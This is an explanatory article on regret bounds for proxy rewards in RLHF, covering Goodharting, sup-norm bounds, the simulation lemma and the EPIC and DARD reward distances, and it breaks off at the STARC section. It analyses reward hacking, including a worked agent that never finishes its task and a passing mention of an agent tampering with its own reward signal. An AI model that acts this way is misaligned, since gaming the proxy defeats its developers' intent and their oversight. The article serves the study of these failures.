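# Regret Bounds for Approximate Rewards in RLHF: What They Can and Cannot Guarantee Against Goodharting

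## What is a regret bound for an approximate reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, towards goals that nobody can write down exactly. People compare outputs, a model learns from their comparisons to score new outputs, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that score well. The learned score only approximates what people want, so training hard enough against it can produce bad outputs that score well. A regret bound is a theorem that the trained system falls short of the best possible one by at most a stated amount, provided that the approximate score is close to the right one in some stated sense and certain other conditions hold.

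### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning studies an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

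The return of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it collects. If a task has no natural end, that sum may be infinite, so theorists multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

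There is a second way to compute the return, and much of the theory leans on it. Instead of following the agent through time, one can count how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure η(s,a) of a policy takes the probability that the agent is in state s and chooses action a at step t, multiplies it by γᵗ, and adds this up over all steps. Regrouping the sum over time into a sum over state-action pairs gives

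J(π) = Σ η(s,a) · r(s,a), over all pairs (s,a),

where J(π) is the return of policy π and r the reward. So the return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights.

Papers scale those weights differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies them by 1−γ, so they add up to 1 and the return becomes an average reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves that factor out. Suppose a thermostat policy keeps the room in the right band for 90% of its discounted time. Its return is 0.9 on the averaged scale and, at γ = 0.99, 90 on the other. Because the two scales differ by a factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), anyone comparing regret bounds has to check which scale each one uses.

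The weighted sum also shows where errors in a reward do harm. If two reward functions disagree, the returns they assign to a given policy differ by the sum of their disagreements at each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. An error at a pair the policy never visits doesn't affect its return. But training changes how often the policy visits each pair, so the same error may have a large effect later.

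### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The true reward is the function that scores behaviour as the designers want it scored, and it is usually unknown. The proxy reward is the approximation that training optimises instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the proxy may come from human annotations, another AI system's labels or a program that checks answers. The definitions here are the same for all three.

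Regret here is the best achievable true return minus the true return of the single finished policy that training produced. Zero regret means that no better policy was available. Chi and colleagues express the same idea as accuracy: a policy is ε-accurate if, from every starting state, its value lies within ε of the optimum. Regret also commonly means the losses accumulated over successive rounds of learning, and Chi and colleagues use it that way when they report a regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds for one online form of RLHF.

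A regret bound for an approximate reward says that regret is at most some function of the reward error and other quantities. The error measures the gap between the proxy and the true reward. The simplest measure is the sup-norm error, which is the largest gap over all states and actions. The other quantities usually include the effective horizon or some measure of how well the training data cover what the policy does. A bound is useful only to the extent that these quantities can be known. Because the true reward is hidden, the error can't be computed, and any claim that it is small has to be justified in another way.

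Goodharting occurs when the true return first rises and then falls as training optimises the proxy harder. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam results, which track what students know until the incentive to score well grows strong enough to encourage cheating. The initial rise is essential to the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that optimising the exact negative of the true reward would also make the true return fall, but no one would have called that a reasonable proxy. Regret can also be high without Goodharting, for example when a policy's true return climbs to a mediocre level and stays there.

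### How RLHF builds its proxy

The recipe that later work treats as standard appeared in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It starts with a language model pretrained to predict text. OpenAI fine-tuned this model on demonstrations that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, which means that reinforcement learning starts from it and stays more or less close to it.

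Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons.

Turning comparisons into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x,y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

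Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 0.2 is preferred 55% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the formula to a model in which a person perceives the value of each option with some random noise and picks whichever looks better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula.

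Fitting the proxy is then a statistical estimation problem. The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, and training looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, training minimises −log σ(r̂(x,y₊) − r̂(x,y₋)), averaged over the data, where r̂ is the proxy and y₊ is the response that the labeller preferred to y₋. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which response is best, so a proxy's values can be far from the true rewards without doing harm.

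The fitted reward approximates the reward behind the labels, which may not be what the designers had in mind. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The survey also recounts an earlier experiment by Ziegler and colleagues with four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their paid labellers only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. More comparisons shrink the statistical error in r̂ but do not reduce this disagreement. A theorem that assumes labellers choose according to the true reward does not account for it.

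In the last stage OpenAI trained the policy on about 31,000 further prompts to raise the proxy reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

maximise E[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the reference did. The paper gives the purpose of the penalty as limiting over-optimisation of the reward model. The coefficient β sets its strength, and the problem has an exact solution, which Chi and colleagues write as

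π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. When β is very large, the factors are nearly equal and the policy stays close to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the response with the highest proxy reward approaches one, provided its reference probability was not zero. Real training only approaches this solution, because the algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network and cannot set each probability separately.

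RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert divides the training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

### Why one decision per prompt

Most of the theory takes the prompt as given and treats the whole response as one action, after which the reward arrives and the episode ends. In reinforcement learning, this is called a contextual bandit problem. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, but this is more complicated.

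The simplification loses little because nothing random happens between tokens. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so a sequence of tokens and a path through states are the same thing. *REBEL* (2024) uses this fact to treat the entire response as a single option. The reward also usually scores the response as a whole, and implementations commonly apply no discount within it. OpenAI described its InstructGPT set-up as a bandit environment.

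With only one decision, there is effectively no horizon, and the occupancy measure for a prompt reduces to the probabilities of its possible responses. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so any collection of comparisons covers only a negligible fraction of them.

The single-step model fits less well once a system acts over several turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts single-step preference-based fine-tuning with training agents that call tools, read the results and act again. A search engine or a user may return something the agent could not have predicted, and early actions affect which situations the agent faces later. The analysis of such systems therefore has to include states, transitions and the horizon again.

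### A worked example

One prompt and three possible responses are enough to show most of the difficulties, and later calculations return to these numbers.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.499 |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 0.001 |

The proxy is exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C, a response so rare under the reference policy that comparisons sampled from that policy would almost never include it. Labellers who chose by the true reward would prefer A to C 73% of the time, but the proxy predicts 45%.

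Maximising the proxy without a penalty produces a policy that always picks C, because C has the highest proxy reward, 1.2. That policy's true return is 0 and the best achievable is 1, so its regret is 1, the maximum possible in this example. The reference policy, which involves no reinforcement learning, has a true return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.499 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.8992, so its regret is only 0.1008.

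### Three different promises

Theorems about approximate rewards give different guarantees that are easy to confuse. A theorem may guarantee low regret, meaning that the final policy performs nearly as well as the best one. It may instead guarantee that the final policy is no worse than the reference policy, or that the true return never drops during optimization.

Whether low regret is the strongest of these depends on how small the bound is. In the example, a guarantee that regret is at most 0.2 permits a policy that always answers B. That policy has a true return of 0.8, so the developers would have done better to keep the reference policy. Only a bound of 0.1008 or less rules out doing worse than the reference policy. When the reference policy is already good, a regret bound must be tight to be useful to a developer.

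A guarantee that a policy will do no worse than the reference has the opposite weakness. The reference policy itself satisfies it, however large its regret, and if the reference always answered C, any policy would satisfy it. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold to define reward hacking. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy counts as hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the reference had. A proof that a proxy is not hackable in this sense, like the corollary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), therefore does not show how far the result is from the best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* credits Skalse and colleagues with a stricter notion, on which any strict decrease in expected true performance from optimising the proxy counts. Anyone who claims to have "prevented reward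 hacking" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

The remaining promise, that the true return never falls during training, rules out Goodharting. Suppose training moves the policy from the reference to choosing A every time, and then to choosing A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time. The true return rises from 0.8992 to 1, then falls to 0.95. This is Goodharting, yet the final policy still beats the reference and has a regret of only 0.05. If training starts at the reference and the true return never falls, the final policy cannot be worse than the reference. It can still be far from the best, because training might stop after one small step, before any fall occurs. Karwowski and colleagues therefore prove two separate results. One gives a point at which to stop before the true return can decline, and the other limits the regret that remains after stopping there.

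## How much can be lost if the reward is nearly right everywhere?

If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, a policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 2εH in an undiscounted task of H steps. The proof is short, and no tighter bound follows from the same assumption. The bound's usefulness depends on how often the task gives a reward and on whether anyone can show that ε is small.

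### The proof

Write J(π) for the true return of a policy, Ĵ(π) for its return under the proxy, π* for a policy with the best true return and π̂ for the policy that training produced. Adding and subtracting two proxy returns splits the regret into three terms:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first term measures how much the proxy underestimates the return of the best policy, π*. Both returns in this term are for π*, so it equals the sum of η(s,a) · (r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)) over all state-action pairs, where η is the occupancy measure of π*. The weights η add up to 1/(1−γ) and the two rewards never differ by more than ε, so the sum is at most ε/(1−γ). The last term measures how much the proxy overestimates the return of the learned policy, π̂, and the same argument limits it to ε/(1−γ). The middle term is the proxy return of π* minus that of π̂. If π̂ is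 optimal for the proxy, this term cannot be positive, and the regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

Over H undiscounted steps, the weights add up to H instead, so the bound is 2εH. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses the same step to show that payoff errors of at most α change the return along any path of T steps by at most Tα. The three-term split is also common. *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies it to rewards, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies it to environment models whose rewards and transitions may both be wrong.

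Training rarely finds the policy with the highest proxy return. If π̂ falls short of that return by δ, the middle term is at most δ and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ) + δ. Optimising the proxy harder reduces δ and so lowers the bound, even while the true return is falling. In the example with responses A, B and C, the reference policy has a proxy return of 0.9004, which is 0.2996 below the maximum of 1.2. Its bound is therefore 0.2996 higher than the bound for the policy that always picks C, although its actual regret is 0.1008, compared with 1 for the policy that always picks C. A bound of this kind limits the loss from Goodharting but can't be used to decide when to stop optimising.

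### Why no tighter bound is possible

Suppose a single state has two actions with true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50, so ε = 0.01. A policy that is optimal under the proxy may then pick the worse action every time, losing 0.02, or 2ε, at each step. If the choice repeats forever, the discounted loss is 2ε/(1−γ), exactly the bound.

The example does not rely on an unlucky tie. If we raise both the true reward and the proxy reward of the worse action by the same tiny amount, the proxy strictly favours that action, the errors are no larger, and the loss per step shrinks only by that amount.

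The worst case occurs when the proxy underrates the better action by the full ε and overrates the worse one by the full ε. In a single decision, the proxy can therefore misrank two options only if their true rewards differ by at most 2ε. If the best option beats every other by more than that, the proxy still ranks it first and the regret is zero.

Lobel and Parr also prove a tightness result, but for the error in the estimated value of one fixed policy. When the transitions are correct, their bound reduces to ε/(1−γ), which shows that the first and last terms can each reach their limit separately. The two-action example is still needed to show that both can do so at once.

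### What the horizon does to the guarantee

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so a loss of 2 is 2% of the range. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the bound to 20, but it also raises the largest return to 1,000, so the bound is still 2% of the range. If returns are averaged by multiplying them by 1−γ, the bound is 2ε regardless of the horizon.

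Now suppose the task gives a single reward of 1, on completion. No return can exceed 1, so every policy has a regret below 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. This scale is not unusual. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) calls the normalised total reward of an episode the natural measure for studying how difficulty grows with the horizon. On that scale, a fixed error per step matters more as the task gets longer. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, ε must be no more than 0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and no more than 0.00005 at γ = 0.999.

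The guarantee is weak here because large losses can actually occur. Suppose an agent can finish its task at any step, for a true reward of 1, or wait, for a true reward of 0. The proxy gives 0.99 for finishing and 0.01 for each step of waiting, so it is never off by more than 0.01. Finishing at once has a proxy return of 0.99, waiting forever has a proxy return of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and finishing after some delay falls in between. The proxy-optimal policy therefore never finishes. Its true return is 0 and its regret is 1, the maximum possible.

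Singh and Yee (1994) warn in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that a policy with a small regret in discounted payoff may still be far from succeeding at its task. If the goal is 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 at the goal is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal has a regret of about 0.005. Singh and Yee advise choosing payoffs and discount factors carefully, so that a policy that fails at the task also scores visibly worse.

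### Errors in values and in transitions

Reinforcement learning had bounds like this one long before RLHF, though for other kinds of error. Many algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the best return achievable from each state, or an action-value function Q(s,a), which gives the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Building on a 1987 result of Bertsekas, Singh and Yee showed that small errors in these estimates cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. If the estimated values are within ε of the optimal ones in every state, a policy that always takes the action with the best estimated prospects loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). For estimates of Q, the limit is 2ε/(1−γ).

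The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a compact proof for Q. The policy picks an action whose estimated Q is at least as high as the estimate for the best action. Each estimate may be off by up to ε, so the chosen action's true Q is at most 2ε below the best action's. This is the most the policy can lose from one wrong choice if it acts optimally afterwards. But it may make a similar mistake at every later step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

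The bound for errors in Q has the same formula as the bound for errors in reward, but the units differ. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 is 1% of the reward's range but only 0.01% of the range of Q. Converting one kind of error into the other loosens the bound. A reward error of ε can shift the optimal Q by up to ε/(1−γ), and inserting that into the bound for Q gives 2ε/(1−γ)². In the running example this is 200, twice the largest possible return, whereas the direct proof gives 2. The gap arises because the bound for Q allows errors to vary freely from state to state, while values computed from a single proxy reward must be consistent across states.

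Value errors are easier to bound than reward errors. Singh and Yee concede, citing Williams and Baird, that nobody can compute ε without knowing the optimal values, but they give an upper limit on it due to Porteus. The limit is the largest change that one more round of the standard update makes to the estimate, divided by 1−γ. This works because the update uses the known reward. In RLHF the update would use the proxy, so the check could show how far a policy is from proxy-optimal, which bears on δ, but not how far the proxy is from the true reward.

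For errors in transitions the classical result is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved it for an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores, and has to know when the model is good enough to plan with. Lobel and Parr state it for rewards between 0 and 1. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε_T in total, then its estimate of any policy's value is off by at most

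ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The reward part is the same ε/(1−γ) as before. The transition part contains the square of the effective horizon, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe compared with model error. This is because a wrong reward loses the agent ε without changing its state, while a wrong transition can put the agent in a different state and lose it all the reward still to come.

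Lobel and Parr found that the transition part exaggerates when errors are large. The usual proof in effect lets the model misplace a further ε_T of probability at each step, which soon adds up to more probability than there is. They instead follow the overlap between the real and the modelled distribution over states, which after t steps is still at least (1−ε_T/2)ᵗ. This leads to a bound that cannot be improved:

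1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

A two-state example attains the new bound. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, but in the model it moves to a state with reward 0 with probability ε_T/2 per step. With γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.05 and no reward error, the older bound allows an error of 247.5 in a quantity that cannot exceed 100, while the new one allows 71.2. The two bounds agree for very small errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that such bounds' dependence on the horizon is structurally tight, but dependence on the squared horizon is tight only when the errors are small.

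The table compares a 0.01 error of each kind, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 100. The figures for transitions are twice the error in a single policy's value because the three-term split counts that error once for each of the two policies.

| What is off by up to 0.01 | Limit on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
| Optimal action values Q | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
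| Optimal state values | 2γε/(1−γ) | 1.98 |
| Transitions, older lemma | γε/(1−γ)² | 99 |
| Transitions, Lobel and Parr | twice their bound | 66.2 |

A language model that writes a single response has no transition error, so only the reward error remains. Transition error returns if a developer trains an agent with simulated users or tools that behave differently from real ones.

### One score per response

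When the whole response counts as one action, the horizon is 1 and the bound is 2ε. The bound is the same when each token counts as a separate action, provided that both rewards are zero before the last token, because the error still enters only once. The bound therefore does not grow with the length of the response.

However, ε now stands for the largest error over all complete responses. If a reward model misjudges each paragraph of a long answer slightly and these errors add up, ε grows with the answer's length, so the regret bound still depends on the horizon through ε.

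When an agent is rewarded at every step, the regret bound grows with the number of steps. If an agent works through 50 turns and each turn's reward has an error of up to 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 50 = 1. If each turn's reward can be as high as 1, that is still 2% of the possible total. But if the 50 rewards divide up a total of 1 for the whole task, the bound is as large as that total. A single score for the outcome, with the same error of 0.01, would give a bound of 0.02. The per-turn rewards can match this only if their errors shrink in proportion to their size, so that a reward of at most 0.02 is accurate to within 0.0002.

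### Constants cost nothing, usually

The sup-norm error also counts some harmless disagreements. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. Kearns and Singh rely on this when they assume that payoffs are never negative, noting that adding a large enough constant will make them so. Adding a constant is the simplest case of potential shaping, a broader family of changes that leave the best policy unchanged.

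We can therefore shift the proxy by a constant before applying the bound, choosing the constant that minimizes the largest absolute error. This shift centres the range of the error r̂ − r on zero, so ε becomes half the width of that range. Regret is then at most the full width divided by 1−γ.

In the A/B/C example, the proxy's errors are 0, 0 and 1.2, so ε = 1.2 and the bound is 2.4. Subtracting 0.6 from every proxy reward makes the errors −0.6, −0.6 and 0.6, which reduces ε to 0.6 and the bound to 1.2. The actual regret is 1. The bound is 0.2 higher because the proxy prefers C to A by 0.2, and the bound treats this difference, the middle term of the proof, as zero. Even the improved bound is no use to a developer here, since the true rewards run from 0 to 1 and no policy could have a regret above 1.

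With one decision per prompt, r̂ can differ from r by a separate constant for each prompt without changing the regret. This suits preference data, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine that constant. So the relevant error is the spread of r̂ − r across each prompt's responses.

Adding a constant to the reward is no longer harmless when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose the task that gives a reward of 1 on completion, with γ = 0.99, also gives 0.02 at every step up to and including the last. Finishing at once now returns 1.02, while never finishing returns 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the agent does better by never finishing. The shift is safe only if every policy receives the constant equally often. This holds when each response gets one score, but not when an agent decides when to stop.

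### Errors that hurt in only one direction

The proof never uses accuracy everywhere. It needs the proxy not to underrate π* too much and not to overrate π̂ too much, and *Bounding Goodhart's Law* states the result in this weaker form. The post defines return as an average, so no horizon factor appears, and it asks for three things:

1. On average over what the comparison policy does, r − r̂ is at most ε, so the proxy does not underrate that policy by more than ε.
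2. By the proxy's measure, the learned policy is at most ε worse than the comparison policy.
3. On average over what the learned policy does, r̂ − r is at most ε, so the proxy does not overrate that policy by more than ε.

Regret against the comparison policy is then at most 3ε. If the learned policy is optimal for the proxy, the second condition adds nothing to the bound, which falls to 2ε.

These conditions allow some very large errors. The post imagines states along a line, with a true reward of 1 at the point 1 and 0 elsewhere. A first proxy assigns 1 to the point 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. A second assigns 0.999 to the point 1, 0.001 to the point 0.999, and −10 to the point 2. The second proxy's sup-norm error is 10, ten times that of the first. Yet the second leads the agent to the point 1, while the first leads it to 0.999, where the true reward is 0. The post concludes that a proxy can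 misstate the value of the right things without much harm, but that assigning high value to the wrong things is bad.

The A/B/C example behaves the same way. If the proxy had given C a reward of −5, its largest error would have been 5, but its optimal policy would have picked A and had no regret. Overrating C by only 1.2 loses everything. When in doubt, it is therefore better for a proxy to be too low than too high, and a version of this idea is standard in learning from fixed data. Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning compare a policy that treats the fitted model as correct with a pessimistic one. The first policy's regret depends on uncertainty under both the optimal policy and its own behaviour, while the pessimistic policy's regret depends only on uncertainty under the optimal policy.

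The third condition is also easier to check than the first. Developers have the learned policy, so they can sample its outputs and ask people to score them, though people's scores may not be the true reward. The first condition can't be tested this way because nobody has the optimal policy. But the same algebra works for any comparison policy, so a developer could use the reference policy or a group of human experts instead. The first condition then becomes testable, but the guarantee is weaker: the learned policy is not much worse than the chosen comparison policy.

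The post sketches a procedure that starts by fitting a proxy to human behaviour with known rewards, so that the proxy does not underrate any of that behaviour. It then repeats three steps: optimise a policy against the proxy, collect the policy's behaviour, and lower the proxy's rating of that behaviour without making it underrate the humans. If this succeeds, the final policy is at least about as good as the humans. The post calls the proposal very flawed and offers it only as an illustration. One difficulty concerns the second condition. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the proxy rates highly, including what it overrates, so each round of lowering may lead the policy to new behaviour that the proxy still overrates.

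The inequality holds whatever causes the proxy's errors, as long as both returns refer to the same environment. A reader's comment beneath the post argues that the result covers only "regressional" Goodhart, the mild form in which choosing the highest measured score also favours lucky measurement errors, because it assumes a correct model of the system and no adversary. Those assumptions instead describe the kind of situation in which one could believe the conditions hold. If an agent learns to tamper with its own reward signal, for example, the proxy overrates that behaviour and the third condition fails.

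### Is the bound "horrible"?

A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post about their work on Goodhart's law wrote that regret bounds for the optimal policy of an approximate reward are very hard to obtain. The commenter, apparently Alex Turner (the comment mentions power-seeking theorems proved during a PhD), put the best bound at roughly 2/(1−γ) times the largest reward error and called it "horrible". The commenter also called it extremely dubious to assume that training finds the optimal policy.

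Adding δ formally answers the second complaint. On the first, the commenter is right that someone who knows only the largest error can't do better. How much the factor 1/(1−γ) matters depends on the task. If every step gives reward, the factor is mostly a matter of units. It is ruinous for a long task that gives reward only once but has an error at every step, and it drops out for a single scored response.

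But even without the factor, the bound is useful only if the proxy is very accurate. To rule out doing worse than the reference policy in the A/B/C example, the bound must be at most 0.1008, which requires the proxy's errors to stay within a range of that width across all responses to the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing a reward difference by 0.1008 changes the predicted preference by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the reward model would have to predict people's choices that accurately for every pair of possible responses. The proxy in the example is off by 28 points on A against C.

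Even that accuracy would not be enough. When one response is far better than another, large changes in reward hardly affect the choice. The better response is preferred 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5, and 99.8% when they differ by 6, so a reward model could fit such choices almost perfectly and still be wrong by a whole point. The requirement also covers every response the language model could write, including those that nobody will ever compare, which is why another reader of *Bounding Goodhart's Law* thought uniform bounds very unrealistic in many cases. For ordinary RLHF, then, "horrible" fairly describes what the bound requires of ε, but not how the loss grows once ε is small.

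## Which measures of distance between rewards bound regret?

A useful distance between two rewards should ignore differences that don't change the ranking of policies, and should measure the remaining differences relative to how much return can vary between policies. A family of distances called STARC does both, and gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. An earlier distance, EPIC, bounds regret in a weaker sense. Computing either distance exactly requires the true reward, and the constants in the bounds can be very large.

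### Why raw numerical distance misleads

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the size of the difference between two rewards can misrepresent how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but doesn't change its ranking of policies. The rewards ε·r and −ε·r are nearly equal when ε is small and positive, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

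Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.01 and 0, and the proxy swaps them. The sup-norm error is 0.01, so the bound from the previous section allows a regret of up to 0.02 in a single decision. The actual regret is 0.01, which is within the bound but is also the largest regret possible with these two actions.

Rescaling a reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does matter in RLHF with a KL penalty. Doubling the proxy there has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β, so the trained policy moves further from the reference. A distance that ignores scale therefore misses this effect, which developers still have to control.

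The other harmless change is potential shaping, which generalises the constant shifts discussed earlier. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, take it from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The shaped reward is

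r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When these additions are discounted and summed along a path, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy controls where it starts. (If episodes end, the potential must also be the same in every final state, and zero if episodes vary in length.)

With γ = 0.99, shaping the reward with a potential of 100 in one state and 0 elsewhere adds 99 for entering that state, subtracts 1 for each step spent there, and subtracts 100 for leaving. An agent that enters and stays forever gains 99 and then loses a discounted total of 99. The sup-norm error is 100, but the discounted return of every policy that starts elsewhere is unchanged.

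When the next state is random, a third harmless change is to redistribute reward across the possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. For a fair coin flip, a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails can be replaced with 0.5 for either, because only the expected value affects a policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite their earlier proof that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

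### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step, called canonicalisation, replaces each reward with a standard version from which the shaping has gone:

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)].

The capital letters stand for independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels changes in the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

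EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. This also removes differences in scale. The EPIC distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 when the two versions are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if π* is optimal for the true reward r and π̂ is optimal for the proxy, then

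J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖r‖₂ · D/(1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. It can't be less than 1. Under a uniform coverage distribution it may be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions.

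The constants in the bound mean that the distance must be very small. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ‖r‖₂ = 1, guaranteeing that regret is at most 10 requires a distance of at most 0.00625, or a correlation above 0.9999.

Gleave and colleagues also show that the choice of coverage distribution can make a bad reward measure as close to the true one. In a maze, they tested a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot away from the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half that of a reward learned by regression (0.036). But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true reward. When the coverage distribution mixed random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

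### What EPIC's bound leaves out

EPIC compares rewards on transitions that can never happen, because it draws states independently. Wulfe et al. (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room during training, so the reward model's score for teleporting is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment, which keeps its comparisons closer to transitions that could occur. They give no regret bound for DARD.

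Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound because it depends on ‖r‖₂. They argue that regret should be judged relative to the range of true return, which is the best policy's true return minus the worst policy's. They prove that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds regret measured that way.

The teleporting robot example shows why. Suppose the true reward and the proxy both assign 1,000 to one impossible jump, and that they are tiny and opposed everywhere else. This shared value dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is almost zero, yet a policy optimal for the proxy has the worst possible true return. Gleave and colleagues' inequality still holds, but only because the same value makes ‖r‖₂ enormous.

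In EPIC's defence, a jump that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another, and Gleave and colleagues designed their distance to hold across environments. But they note that no distance that ignores the environment can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

DARD can still depend on the rewards given to impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment where the agent cycles through three states whatever it does. They then define two rewards that are both zero on every possible transition. The rewards rank all policies identically, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

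### How STARC works

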